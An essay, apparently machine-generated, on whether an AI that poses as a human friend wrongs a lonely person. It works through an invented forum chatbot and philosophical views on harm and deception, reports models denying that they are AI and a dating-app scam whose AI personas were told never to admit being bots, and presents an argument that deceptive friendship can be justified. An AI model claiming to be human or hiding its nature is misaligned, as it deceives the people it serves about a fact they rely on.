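# What Wrong Is Done by Undisclosed AI Companionship When Every Interaction Was Pleasant

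## The case and the terms needed to judge it

Undisclosed AI companionship is a friendship or romance that a person forms with an artificial intelligence (AI) while believing that the other party is human. This excludes companion apps, whose users know that software writes the replies. It forms on dating sites, forums and messaging services, where people have only text and perhaps a photograph to go by. Often somebody is after money, and the wrong is clearly fraud. The case is harder when nobody takes anything, the conversation is kind and the person is glad of it. Moral theories differ on whether anyone has wronged such a person and, if so, how.

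The following case is invented to keep the question separate from fraud. Ruth is 58 and has just moved to a town where she knows nobody. On a gardening forum she meets Daniel, and for eight months they exchange messages most evenings, at first about clematis and later about whether the move was a mistake. Daniel is a language model, a program that produces fluent text in reply to what people write. The forum's owner runs it to keep members active. The owner is therefore the operator, meaning the person or company that runs the AI and decides whether to tell users what it is. This section refers to Daniel as "he" because Ruth does. He is kind, asks for nothing and never volunteers that he is an AI. Ruth is happier than she was before they met.

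The case has three versions. In version A, Ruth never learns that Daniel is an AI. In version B, she learns after eight months. In version C, she asks him outright, he answers "yes, I'm human," and she believes him, so the evenings go on as before. In versions A and B, Daniel asks about Ruth's garden but never writes that he has one or that he is a man.

Version A contains no bad moments, so any objection to it must rest on something other than how Ruth feels. Version B adds distress, but about conversations that were all pleasant when they happened. Version C adds an outright falsehood.

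### What "pleasant" leaves open

Saying that every interaction was pleasant rules out theft, threats, cruelty and blackmail. Daniel never asks Ruth for a loan or sulks when she goes out, and the owner never uses what she wrote against her. Much else about the case remains open.

Ruth spent about 170 evenings in these conversations, at five a week for eight months, and might have spent some of them differently had she known. She thinks she confided in one man, but what she said is in the forum's records, where an owner she has never met can read it. She may also have looked for fewer friends, since someone with company most evenings has less reason to join the allotment society. But being in better spirits may have made it easier for her to knock on a neighbour's door, and we can't tell from the description of the case which happened.

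The owner gains something too. Ruth pays no money, but her visits keep the forum lively, and that is why Daniel exists.

### Harm, wrong and silence

To harm someone is to make their life go worse, and to wrong them is to breach a duty you owe them. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A baker who opens a better shop across the road harms the old baker without wronging him. A treasurer who secretly bets your savings on a horse, wins, and puts back more than he took has wronged you but left you better off. So even though Ruth is happier, someone may have wronged her.

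It also doesn't quite show that nobody harmed her, because harm is usually judged by comparison, and there are several possible comparisons. Ruth is better off than she was before she met Daniel. Whether she is better off than she would have been on a forum without him depends on what else she would have done with those evenings. We can also compare her with how she would have fared if the owner had told her on the first night what Daniel was. She might have shrugged and carried on chatting, or logged off for good. If she would have logged off, Daniel's nature is a deal-breaker, meaning a fact that would have led her to refuse had she known it.

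A pro tanto wrong (the Latin means "to that extent") is something that counts against an act but that other considerations can outweigh. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you have to drive an injured stranger to hospital, you do the right thing, but you still owe your friend an explanation because the promise still counted. The distinction matters here because "but she was so much happier" can mean either that there was no wrong or that her happiness outweighed it, and people who say it do not always notice which they mean.

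Deception can be more or less direct. Lying, on the usual definition, is asserting what one believes to be false so that the hearer will believe it. Misleading produces a false belief without a false statement. A lodger who hasn't paid the rent misleads you if you ask whether he has and he truthfully answers, "I saw the landlord this morning." Non-disclosure is leaving a false belief in place by saying nothing. It is the hardest of the three to judge, since people have no general duty to correct one another's mistakes. If a stranger on a train takes you for a teacher, you may let it pass. The same doesn't hold for someone selling a house whose cellar he knows floods, because the buyer is relying on him and would act differently if told.

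Version C plainly contains a false assertion. Versions A and B contain no such obvious falsehood, but the owner did more than stay silent. The owner gave the program a man's first name and placed it on a gardening forum, where any newcomer would take Daniel for another member. That is close to misleading. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s, would have gone further. In an interview played in Radiolab's *Talking to Machines* (2011), he objected that when a machine prints "I understand", the sentence is a lie because "There's no one there". He was talking about people who knew that they were typing to a computer. If he is right, version A also contained lies, on every evening when Daniel sympathised. Most people would probably not go that far, but his objection shows how hard it is to write eight months of friendly messages without a false statement.

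A language model may not be able to lie, because lying requires beliefs and it is unclear whether the model has any. Ruth's complaint, if she has one, does not depend on the answer, because the owner knows what Daniel is, benefits from her mistake and could end it with one line of text. Daniel could say "yes, I'm human" in version C without the owner having planned it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models from the major vendors and found that they readily denied being AI, even under explicit instructions to disclose it. An owner who wrote that answer into Daniel's instructions is more to blame than one who never thought about it, though the second could have foreseen the question.

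People can also keep a false belief despite an honest notice. Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot, told Radiolab that users could read, right in front of them, that it was a bot and never a human, but that he still got several emails a day from people who believed otherwise. Ruth's case is different because she was given no notice.

Catfishing and parasocial relationships both resemble this case but differ from it. Catfishing is carrying on an online relationship, usually a romantic one, under a false identity. Scott's *Trapped in an Imaginary World* traces the word to the 2010 documentary *Catfish*. Unlike an AI companion, a catfish is a person, who may come to care about the one deceived. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with someone who does not know you, such as a broadcaster. A broadcaster's admirer usually knows that the broadcaster has never heard of them,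 whereas Ruth gets an answer to everything she writes.

### Cases on record

People do form ties like Ruth's. In *From Russia, with Love*, published in Scientific American in 2007, the psychologist Robert Epstein describes corresponding with a chatbot for nearly four months before he realized it wasn't a person, even though in the early 1990s he had directed the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell computer programs from people. He met "Ivana" through an online dating service. She supposedly lived in California, then admitted to living in Russia. Her emails were warm and her English was poor. After two months he grew uneasy because there had been no phone calls, her letters kept returning to her mother and friends, and she ignored any specific remark, such as one about Vladimir Putin. In January she described a walk in the park in Nizhny Novgorod on a day when a weather site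 showed 12 degrees Fahrenheit and heavy snow there. Finally he sent her random keystrokes, signed with love, and received another long letter about her mother.

Epstein told Radiolab four years later that "it felt like we were bonding". He had offered Ivana dates for a trip to Moscow. When he realized she was a chatbot, he felt like "an incredible fool", especially given his profession. He also said it had happened again with another supposed woman, and that this time a programmer in Britain wrote to tell him he was talking to a chatbot. In this second episode, which is close to version B, he learned the truth from someone else instead of working it out himself.

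Epstein's is the documented case closest to Ruth's. He mentions no request for money and no threat, and the letters were affectionate. But the cases also differ. Ivana's emails described parents, friends and walks that did not exist, and with falsehoods throughout, the correspondence was more like version C than version A in that respect. Epstein also wanted a partner he could meet, and the delays had begun to bother him well before he knew their cause. He never found out who ran the program or why, but he guessed that a programmer somewhere in Europe or Russia was refining it on hopeful men.

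The trick also depended on the poor English, which led him to expect little. Operators no longer need to lower expectations this way. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. A later article in Scientific American reported that by 2025 ChatGPT was fooling judges more than 70 percent of the time. The illusion can also last well beyond a few minutes. In a week-long blinded study by Gressel and colleagues, participants trusted a disguised AI more than a human partner. A careful person could therefore make Ruth's mistake.

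Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, is a commercial example. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) that the site had 28,417 fake profiles in 2014, all but three of them female. Staff had built them from the photographs and details of members who had been inactive for a year or more. The profiles sent men "winks", automated replies and stock messages, which recipients could not tell from real members' messages. Until April 2013, the FTC alleged, this led many men to buy full memberships to write back.

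Accounts differ on whom the programs approached. The FTC said they contacted members with no credit in their accounts, but according to an Ernst & Young report for the parent company, described in Fortune (2016), they started conversations with paying customers. The company paid $1.6 million to settle with the FTC and a group of states (FTC, 2016), but the settlement also covered a data breach affecting 36 million users, so the sum was not a penalty for the fake women alone.

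The Ashley Madison case differs greatly from Ruth's. The operator sought and received payment, and Morris (2016), in *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters*, reported that it also threatened to expose customers who complained, which would not count as pleasant. The relationships were slight and served more to lure customers than to keep them company, and the complaint describes no friendship that lasted for months. One rule is still relevant to Ruth's case. Under the statute that the FTC enforces, a deceptive omission of a material fact counts as deception, just as a misrepresentation does. Silence about Daniel would therefore not be excused merely because it was silence, at least where the forum was doing business with Ruth. The charge about the Ashley Madison profiles, however, was that the site made a misrepresentation by conveying to men that real women were writing to them.

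The largest recent case had the same motive and much better conversation. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disclosed "a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users" that ran on Claude, the company's language model. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details. A studio ran more than 20 apps that promised real people, but about three in four of the matches users saw were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, mostly in the United States, and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Part-time workers stepped in when someone wanted a video call or a photograph.

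Where the AI alone ran an account, the operators instructed it never to admit to being a bot, which made version C company policy. They also kept a list of users who had begun to suspect. Users spent credits to chat and had to buy more when they ran out, so the case fails the "no money" condition. The headline of CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) suggests that some of the chats may still have been pleasant. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, people had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and the model stayed in character even though its own reasoning had identified the potential for harm. Ruth might have shared similar confidences, but these people were paying by the message.

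This report excludes hidden uses of AI in courtship where a real suitor is behind the messages. Futurism's *Smooth Talker* describes a Moscow man who programmed OpenAI's models to talk to well over 5,000 women on his behalf. The women were wrong about who was writing, but the man might eventually have met one of them. In Ruth's case, the only person behind Daniel is the forum's owner, who has no interest in meeting her.

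None of these is the pure case, which is unsurprising because a pure case is unlikely to be recorded. A person in version A never learns the truth and so never complains. A regulator has little to pursue when the operator takes no money, and Epstein discovered Ivana only because the program worked badly. The records therefore overrepresent fraud and clumsy programs, and we can infer very little from them about how many people are in Ruth's position now.

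### Five answers

No one in version A will ever come forward to say what was wrong with it, so we have to judge it by argument, and there are five different answers. The first is that nothing was wrong, because the deception pleased Ruth and took nothing from her. The second is that it harmed her although she never felt the harm, because her life was going less well than she believed. The third, based on respect, is that the owner wronged Ruth by managing her through a false belief, whatever that did for her happiness. The fourth, based on consent, is that Ruth agreed to spend her evenings with a man but never agreed to what actually took place. The fifth is that she was missing the thing she thought she had, a friend who cared about her.

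## The view that a pleasant deception does no wrong

Ruth had eight months of good evenings, and in version A nothing ever spoils them. The simplest defence of the forum's owner is that Ruth enjoyed herself and lost nothing, so she has no complaint. Hedonists about welfare can support this defence because they hold that only experience makes a life go better or worse, so it seems that Ruth has only gained. The political philosopher Charlie Richards goes further and argues that people sometimes have a duty to pretend to be someone's friend.

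### If only experience counts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines ethical hedonism as the view that only pleasure has value and only pain or displeasure has negative value. The version that matters for Ruth concerns welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. *Hedonism* (2015), a chapter in a Routledge handbook on well-being, roughly states this version as the claim that welfare depends wholly on how you feel. Ruth felt interested, amused and less alone. If nothing else bears on her welfare, then who wrote the messages matters only so far as it changes how her life feels, and in version A she never learns the truth about Daniel.

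Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases the view on the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can harm or benefit a person unless it affects how her life feels to her. He argues that if something could harm you without affecting your experience, such as a loss of reputation among people you will never meet, it is hard to see why you would have to be alive for it to harm you. But Bramble thinks that nothing after death can make a life go better or worse. Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became hugely famous after they died, and we still think of their lives as unfortunate. He concludes that harm must work through experience. Bramble admits that the argument isn't decisive, since posthumous fame might help a little without making such a life a fortunate one, and philosophers who believe in posthumous harm will reject his premise about death.

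Even if the experience requirement is true, it doesn't follow that Ruth was better off, because Bramble also judges harm by comparison, in his case with the whole life she would otherwise have had. If Ruth would have joined the allotment society and made two friends there, a hedonist may have to say that Daniel harmed her, even if she never finds out. Hedonism excludes harms that make no difference to how a life feels, but a person can miss out on pleasures without knowing it.

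Bramble also doubts that a false friend could give all the pleasures of a real one. Critics of hedonism often cite a businessman who is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when in fact they despise him. Hedonism seems to imply that his life goes as well as it would if the love and respect were real. Bramble replies that the two lives would not feel the same. Over the years, people who don't love you get small things wrong. They are too impatient or too patient, or they miss the moment to comfort you. The businessman would lack some of the pleasures of love and might never notice. When a reviewer raised the film *Ex Machina*, in which a machine captivates a man, Bramble answered that lust and awe are different from love, and that it was far from clear the machine could supply all of love's pleasures over the long run.

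That was in 2016, and chatbots have since become much better at comforting people. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) reviews an experiment in which people rated a GPT model's replies as more compassionate and responsive than those of trained crisis-line workers. In another, people spent twenty minutes with a person face to face, with a person online, or with the companion chatbot Replika. The conversations with Replika were the most positive in tone, yet participants liked the human partners more and found them more responsive. Neither result is much evidence about a relationship lasting eight months, the kind of span over which Bramble expects the pretence to fall short. Robert Nozick's experience machine is an imagined device that gives its user any experiences she likes. Bramble accepts that if he is wrong about machines, and this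 one could work out how a loving friend behaves, then plugging in would be best for her.

None of this yet shows that the owner did Ruth no wrong, since the treasurer who gambled with your savings and won also left you better off. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, would settle whether she was wronged by making pleasure and pain the only guide to what we ought to do. By that standard, the deception was right only if it produced at least as much happiness as the owner's other options, such as telling Ruth what Daniel was or introducing her to another newcomer. Bramble does not follow Bentham here, and says that hedonism, if true, would not entitle anyone to force people into things merely because they would find them pleasant.

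### Richards's argument for pretending

Richards's argument does not depend on hedonism. In *Lying to Make Friends* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, 2024), he grants that deception probably always harms the person deceived and that a false friendship lacks something of value, but argues that the deception can still be right.

Richards starts from a difficulty about social rights, the idea that people have a claim on others for company. In a case he calls Fake Friend, Annie thinks she is friends with Betty because Betty does everything a friend would do. But Betty only pretends to value Annie and the relationship for their own sake. Richards calls such a relationship defective. Suppose Betty had a duty to give Annie a real friendship. She couldn't fulfil it by acting from duty, because friendship requires caring about the friend. But she could give Annie the belief that they are friends by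 acting from duty.

Richards thinks that this belief gives people much of what they need from company. Loneliness causes suffering and depression and saps the confidence to pursue anything worthwhile, mainly through the feeling of being alone. A child can gain security from wrongly believing that her parents love her, and miss out on it if they love her but cannot show it. He thinks actual social contact is also necessary, so sending a lonely person money would not be enough.

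The other half of the argument is that deception is permissible, and sometimes obligatory, when it is a necessary and proportionate way to prevent serious harm. Most people would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Richards would also lie to a man who is trying to kill only because someone has drugged him, and so has done nothing to forfeit his claim to the truth. In a third example, a spy lies to her father about her job because the truth would put him in danger. He is both the person deceived and the person protected, as Ruth would be.

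Richards applies these principles to a central case in which Grandma is alone most of the time and only her grandson visits. He doesn't care about her and comes because he believes he must, but he has convinced her that he cherishes their time together. Without that belief she would stop valuing his visits and fall into agony and depression. Richards concludes that the grandson has a duty to keep up the pretence, provided he has tried and failed to feel real affection.

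Strangers can have such duties too. In Paramedic, an injured motorcyclist who may never walk again asks how bad his injuries are. Becoming upset would make things worse, so the paramedic, who is not a cheerful person, has to chat about the man's day and act as if nothing much is wrong. The stakes are small in Lunch, where an office worker with no friends at work faces another embarrassing meal alone. A colleague finds him boring and would rather sit with someone else, but Richards thinks she should join him for half an hour and pretend to enjoy it, even if he has plenty of friends outside work.

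### Self-knowledge, paternalism and Brownlee's machine

One worry is that Grandma is wrong about her grandson and also about what her own life is like and how much love it contains. Richards admits that this is difficult to answer, but he replies that her ignorance harms her less than the misery that would replace it.

The deception may also be paternalistic, because Grandma's grandson takes away her decision about whether to live with a comforting falsehood. Richards answers with a case in which two boulders are rolling towards a woman. The first will kill her, the second will break her leg, and a bystander can stop only one. She asks him to stop the second because she would rather die than have a broken leg. Richards thinks the bystander should ignore her, because such an unreasonable refusal of help doesn't count. He says the same of a desperately lonely person who would refuse a deceptive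 friendship.

The comparison is less convincing than the rest of his argument. It is hard to understand someone who prefers death to a broken leg, but many sensible people say they would want to know if a relative's affection was faked, even if knowing hurt them. If that preference is reasonable, the boulder case doesn't show that we may override it.

Richards also uses Paramedic to explain why the deceiver can't simply ask first. If the paramedic says "Do you want me to be honest?", the injured man will guess that the news is bad, and no later reassurance will work. Richards therefore relies on hypothetical consent, meaning what the person would say if someone could ask. He suspects that most people would choose a life with some deceptive relationships over a painful life without them. In grave cases, he thinks that even a hypothetical refusal may not be valid. In minor cases, he concedes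 that a person can reasonably prefer a lonely lunch to a pleasant but deceitful one, so the would-be deceiver has to look for evidence of what this person would want, and that evidence may rule out the deception.

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee holds that people have a right to decent social connections, and that merely believing they have them is not enough. She imagines Sophie, who has been forced into an experience machine, where she has no human contact but believes she is living among ordinary people. Richards agrees that it is wrong to confine Sophie if she could have a life with real friends. But if the only alternative were isolation and agony, he thinks it would be irrational for her to leave. In response to the view that misery in the real world is always better, he imagines two people who both face lifelong torture from a medical condition, one of whom plugs into a machine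 that makes him believe he is living free of pain. Richards thinks this person's life clearly goes better, and that one needn't be a hedonist to agree, because everyone gives some weight to pleasure and pain.

He adds that a false friendship is nothing like a total illusion. Someone who feels that she belongs is more likely to make real friends and take on real projects, so the false friendship may bring more that is real into her life. This causal claim may not hold for AI.

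### How the conditions apply to Ruth

Ruth is lonely, but unlike Grandma, she shows no sign that she would fall into agony without Daniel. Her need is closer to the office worker's, though the deception is as large as in Grandma's case. Richards's argument is weakest here, because the benefit is modest, the falsehood is large, and by his own account what Ruth would have wanted counts.

The owner could have tried to find out, but never did. A paramedic can't ask without giving the answer away, but a forum can ask every new member whether they mind some accounts being AI, without saying which. Asking might make people a little warier, but it would not expose Daniel.

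Richards also thinks leaving a false belief alone is easier to justify than creating one. But even in versions A and B the owner did more than stay silent, so this distinction helps the owner less. Richards would also allow the outright lie in version C if the stakes were high enough.

Whether the owner had to deceive Ruth depends partly on how much an openly labelled chatbot would have helped her. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest thing to a direct test, run in April 2023. Participants chatted for fifteen minutes with a chatbot they knew to be one, the same chatbot passed off as a person, or another participant. Loneliness fell in all three groups, and the disguise seems to have added almost nothing. The effect size, which expresses the fall relative to how widely scores vary, was 0.25 for the labelled chatbot, 0.30 for the disguised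 one and 0.24 for the human.

The comparison is weak. Only 37 percent of those who talked to the disguised chatbot believed it was human, and the researchers excluded the rest, leaving 32 people. Those 32 were lonelier at the start than the people who talked to the labelled chatbot, with an average score of 42.7 against 33.5, so their loneliness had more room to decrease. Participants also used a 2023 model for only 15 minutes, and an attachment like Ruth's takes longer to form. Still, other evidence is consistent with the finding. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people confided in what they believed was either a chatbot or a human, and their mood improved equally in both cases. They also report that users of companion apps often believe both that the program can't care about them and that it makes them happy. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge quotes a Reddit user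 with an AI partner who doesn't doubt "the reality of my relationship with her".

A longer study complicates this. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, assigned 296 first-semester students to two weeks of daily texting with either a chatbot called Sam or another first-year student they didn't know, or to writing a short journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam improved the students' mood but reduced their loneliness no more than the journal did. Only those who texted a person ended up less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cautions that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether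 Sam remembered conversations from one day to the next.

A defender of the owner could take Li's result as support. If people gain more when they think someone is there, then Ruth may have benefited from her false belief, and an honest Daniel would have helped her less. The study can't settle this, because nobody in it texted a chatbot disguised as a student. It does show that lonely newcomers can help one another. An owner who wanted Ruth to have company could have paired her with another member of the gardening forum, without deceiving her. In Li's study, texting another person worked better than texting the chatbot.

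Even without that alternative, the owner has trouble meeting the necessity condition. If Ruth would have gone on chatting just as happily had she known, the owner could have told her, and the deception achieved nothing. If she would have refused Daniel's company on learning he was an AI, she could not have had it without the deception, but Richards thinks refusals matter at her level of need. The deception passes both tests only if Ruth wouldn't object to an unidentified AI among the members but would get less from Daniel if she knew he was the AI. Some people may well be like that. Patients in drug trials agree beforehand not to be told whether their pills are real, partly because knowing would change the effect, but nobody asked Ruth for that kind of agreement.

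### What the owner gets out of it

The grandson gains only a clear conscience from his visits, while the owner gains a livelier forum, but this need not count against the owner. Richards says that it makes no difference whether the paramedic is kind out of duty or because it is part of the job, and a grandson who hoped for an inheritance would comfort Grandma just as well. A strict utilitarian would even count the owner's gain and the other members' pleasure in the deception's favour.

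Richards has a principle that rules out this last move. He imagines a rescuer who has two ways to save a drowning man. In one, the man loses a finger, and in the other, a bystander does. The rescuer should choose the first, because it is easier to justify harming someone for his own benefit than for somebody else's. Being misled is a harm to Ruth. Her company in the evenings might justify it, but a busier forum cannot, or at least not nearly so easily. So only the benefits to Ruth should be weighed against the harm, not the owner's profit.

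The profit does give us reason to distrust the owner's judgement. The owner has to decide that Ruth is lonely enough, that nothing honest would work as well and that she would not have minded, and makes money each time the answer is yes. The owner also has a reason to keep Daniel going after he has stopped doing Ruth any good. Smith and colleagues report that Microsoft measures the success of its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns in a session, which rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth. More turns may mean better company, but they may also mean that someone has put off going out. In *Cruel Companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companies selling AI companions exploit loneliness. Those companies' customers, unlike Ruth, at least know what they are buying.

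### From human pretenders to software

Richards writes about people who pretend, and some of what makes his cases persuasive is missing when a program does it. The grandson first tries to love his grandmother and pretends only because he fails. She is mistaken about his feelings, but she is right that he has given up his afternoon to be with her. Richards also mentions research showing that people who meet repeatedly around a shared interest often come to like each other, so a dutiful visitor may end up with less to pretend about. The forum's owner, by contrast, has not tried to befriend Ruth and spends no evenings with her.

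In one respect the argument fits software better than it fits people. Richards limits the duty to deceive by how much it demands of the deceiver, since nobody must give up their whole life to a person they find dull. A program doesn't get bored, and running Daniel costs the owner little. Without that limit, the argument may recommend false friends for every lonely person whom nobody has managed to befriend. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects even to companions that companies openly sell as AI. According to Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, he thinks that a digital companion may make someone feel less lonely for a moment but leaves them just as alone, and that offering one instead of human care lets governments avoid their responsibilities. If he is right, hiding that a companion is AI can only make matters worse.

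Richards could reply that feeling less alone is most of what matters, and research on relationships partly supports him. Smith and colleagues set out a leading account of intimacy, in which closeness grows when one person discloses something and the other's response makes her feel understood, validated and cared for. On this account, closeness depends on how she perceives the response. A program can make someone feel this way, and participants in some experiments have.

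But people get more from a relationship than feeling understood. Smith and colleagues also point to the pleasure of being chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise, and to the benefit of helping and making sacrifices for a partner. People who support those close to them may even live longer. In Li's study, the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return the kindness when writing to a person. Li suggests that the chatbot conversations lacked the chance to give something back.

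Ruth's mistaken belief that Daniel picked her out from the other members could supply part of this, since she may get some of the pleasure of being chosen. Helping him is harder, because he asks for nothing. He has no troubles for her to comfort him about, so the program would have to make some up. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which a chatbot eased people's stress most when it both offered sympathy and disclosed something about itself. For a program posing as a man, such a disclosure would usually be a lie. The more of a friendship's benefits the owner wants Daniel to deliver, the more lies the program has to tell, and the more the deception in versions A and B becomes like the one in C.

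Richards's hope that a comforting falsehood leads to real friendships also needs evidence, and there is little for software, though some of it is encouraging. Smith and colleagues quote a Replika user who said "I blossomed after I met my Replika" and had begun doing things that once frightened them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) allows that a well-designed companion could help people approach human relationships with more maturity and skill.

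The measurements mostly point the other way. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, also described by Smith and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT daily reported socialising less with other people by the end, especially if they had used it for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced human contact, though this does not prove cause. In Kraut and Yang's *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some said they had asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from the AI. Most of these users wanted help with work, not a friend, so the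 study bears only indirectly on Ruth.

None of these people thought they were writing to a human, and we don't know which way that belief would change the results. Ruth might gain more confidence from a friend she believes is human than from one she knows is software. She might also feel less need to look for another friend.

Richards ends with an unresolved worry that if people came to accept this kind of deception as a duty, they might grow suspicious of one another, and the harm to social life might be too great. His deceivers are grandsons and colleagues, who each have time to fool only a few people, but the studio behind the fake dating apps that Anthropic exposed ran thousands of personas. If every well-meaning operator had Richards's permission to deceive, a newcomer to a forum would have reason to doubt each friendly stranger who wrote to her, including the sincere ones.

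## The view that the person is harmed without knowing it

Richards grants that deception probably harms the person deceived, but argues that the harm can be worth it. It isn't obvious what the harm is when the person feels only pleasure. Some philosophers answer that how well a life goes depends partly on facts outside the person's mind, so a life can go worse without feeling worse. If they are right, Ruth loses something in version A every evening she spends with Daniel.

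### Nagel, Nozick and Kagan

Nagel (1970) gives a classic statement of the idea in *Death*, which asks how death can be bad for someone who is no longer there to mind it. People who deny that it can be bad often say that what you don't know can't hurt you. Nagel points out that, on this view, it is no misfortune for a man if his friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely, so long as he never suffers from it. Nor would it be a misfortune for a dead writer if the world came to believe that his brother wrote all his books.

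Nagel finds this hard to accept, and blames the assumption that good and bad fortune must be states a person is in at a particular moment, as pain is. To judge whether someone is fortunate, we often need to know their history, or what might have happened instead. One of his examples is a man who cheerfully wastes his life looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants. Other misfortunes are relations between a person and circumstances he may never come across, and Nagel counts being deceived among them. Such a misfortune needn't have a date, just as it makes no sense to ask when Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV. So a defender of this view needn't say on which evening Daniel harmed Ruth, or what the harm felt like. Nagel adds that if betrayal is bad in itself, we can see why it is reasonable for people to suffer when they discover it.

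His most vivid example is less useful here. A brain injury leaves an intelligent adult in the condition of a contented infant, and a custodian can satisfy the few desires he still has. Most people would call this a disaster for the man, though he doesn't mind. But he has also lost the pleasures of adult life, and a hedonist can count that loss by comparing his life with the one he would otherwise have had. The betrayed man is a better test because his life may feel exactly as it would have with loyal friends.

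Nozick's thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (1974) also keeps feelings fixed and changes the facts. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain while you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside you don't know you are there. Nozick expects readers to refuse to plug in. He thinks we want to do things, not merely experience doing them, and want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone in the tank is not brave, kind or anything else. We may also want contact with a reality that people did not make.

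In 1989 Nozick described a life closer to Ruth's. We would not want our children to live happily on deceptions they never detect, with critics who only pretend to admire their work and a spouse who has secret affairs. According to Nozick, such a person takes pleasure in being loved because he believes he is loved and wants that to be true. Similarly, Ruth enjoys it when Daniel asks about the move because she thinks a man wants to know the answer.

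Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, Ruth writes her own messages, and her garden and her doubts about the move are real. His complaint that the machine's user does nothing and isn't any particular sort of person doesn't apply to her. He also doesn't object to limited spells in the machine, which might even change someone for the better. His remaining case against Daniel is that Ruth is out of touch with the facts in one part of her life, which she cares about a good deal.

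The deceived businessman, a case Bramble tried to accommodate within hedonism, comes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Dan Weijers, 2017) restates the case with two men whose experiences are identical, only one of whom is deceived. The deceived man's wife is unfaithful, his children and neighbours are using him, and his business partner is stealing from a company that will soon go bankrupt. Most people think the other man's life was better, and if they are right, hedonism is false.

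Kagan is more cautious in *Me and My Life*, where he separates how well off a person is from how well his life goes. The deception may have made the businessman's life worse without making him worse off, because it changed nothing in his body or mind. If that is right, Daniel may have spoiled part of Ruth's life without harming her, and it isn't clear that she could complain of it on her own behalf.

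The betrayed man and the businessman are mistaken, but people also despise and use them, and one of them is being robbed. Nobody despises Ruth, so we may learn rather little about her from our pity for these men.

### Fehige and Wessels's argument

Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, argue that the false belief is itself part of the harm. They start with intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. People can have such desires without thinking about them. Even while asleep, for example, most people want their friends to be safe. A desire is fulfilled if what the person wants is the case and frustrated if it isn't, whether or not they ever find out.

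The next premise is that a person's welfare consists in the fulfilment of these desires. How much welfare she has depends on how many desires she has, how strong they are and how long they last. The value of an outcome depends on how much welfare each person has in it, and people ought to bring about as much value as they can. Fehige and Wessels leave open whether only the total matters or whether gains to the worse off count for more. Particular duties, such as a duty not to mislead people, derive from this general duty and hold other things being equal.

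On this theory, Mary is harmed when she desires that something be so and it isn't. The desire is in her mind, but what would satisfy it can be anywhere. In one of Fehige and Wessels's examples, Mary is dying and makes you secretly promise to have her novel published. Leaving aside other people's enjoyment of the book, a hedonist has no reason to keep the promise, because Mary's only pleasure from it came from believing you. Fehige and Wessels think you have a reason to publish, because Mary wanted her novel published, not a comforting belief that it would be.

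They then claim that most people, most of the time and about most things, desire for its own sake not to have a false belief. Someone who has this desire about a particular matter is harmed as soon as they acquire a false belief about it, even if the belief leads to nothing else. Suppose Mary thinks the shops are still open, walks there in the rain and finds them shut. Her false belief causes a harm, the wasted walk. But if she also wanted not to be wrong about the opening hours, being wrong was already bad for her before she left the house. In their terms, the belief co-constitutes this harm.

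The argument also works for people who want to have true beliefs rather than to avoid false ones. Nobody can hold both a true and a false belief on the same question, so anyone with the false one lacks the true one.

Fehige and Wessels conclude that causing a false belief is often directly wrong, because it completes a harm. It is a pro tanto wrong, though they think it will often be wrong all things considered. They also point out that two claims are enough for this conclusion, without the rest of their theory: that the fulfilment of desires is one part of welfare, and that there is some duty to benefit people or not to harm them. Someone who thinks that pleasure also matters, or that there are duties unconnected with welfare, can accept both claims, but a strict hedonist can't accept the first.

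Their account of deception also covers silence. One person can deceive another by making a false belief persist, so the owner who leaves Ruth's mistake uncorrected can still be deceiving her, even though she made the mistake herself.

### What Ruth wants

To apply this to Ruth, we need a list of her desires. The one below is a guess at what someone in her position would want for its own sake in version A.

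| Ruth's desire | Outcome in version A | Strength and duration |
|---|---|---|
| To enjoy her evenings | Met | Strong, for eight months |
| Not to be wrong about who Daniel is | Frustrated | Probably strong, from the first evening for as long as she would care |
| To have Daniel as a human friend | Frustrated | Strong, for eight months |
| To confide in one person only | Frustrated, since the owner can read her messages | Moderate, for as long as the records exist |
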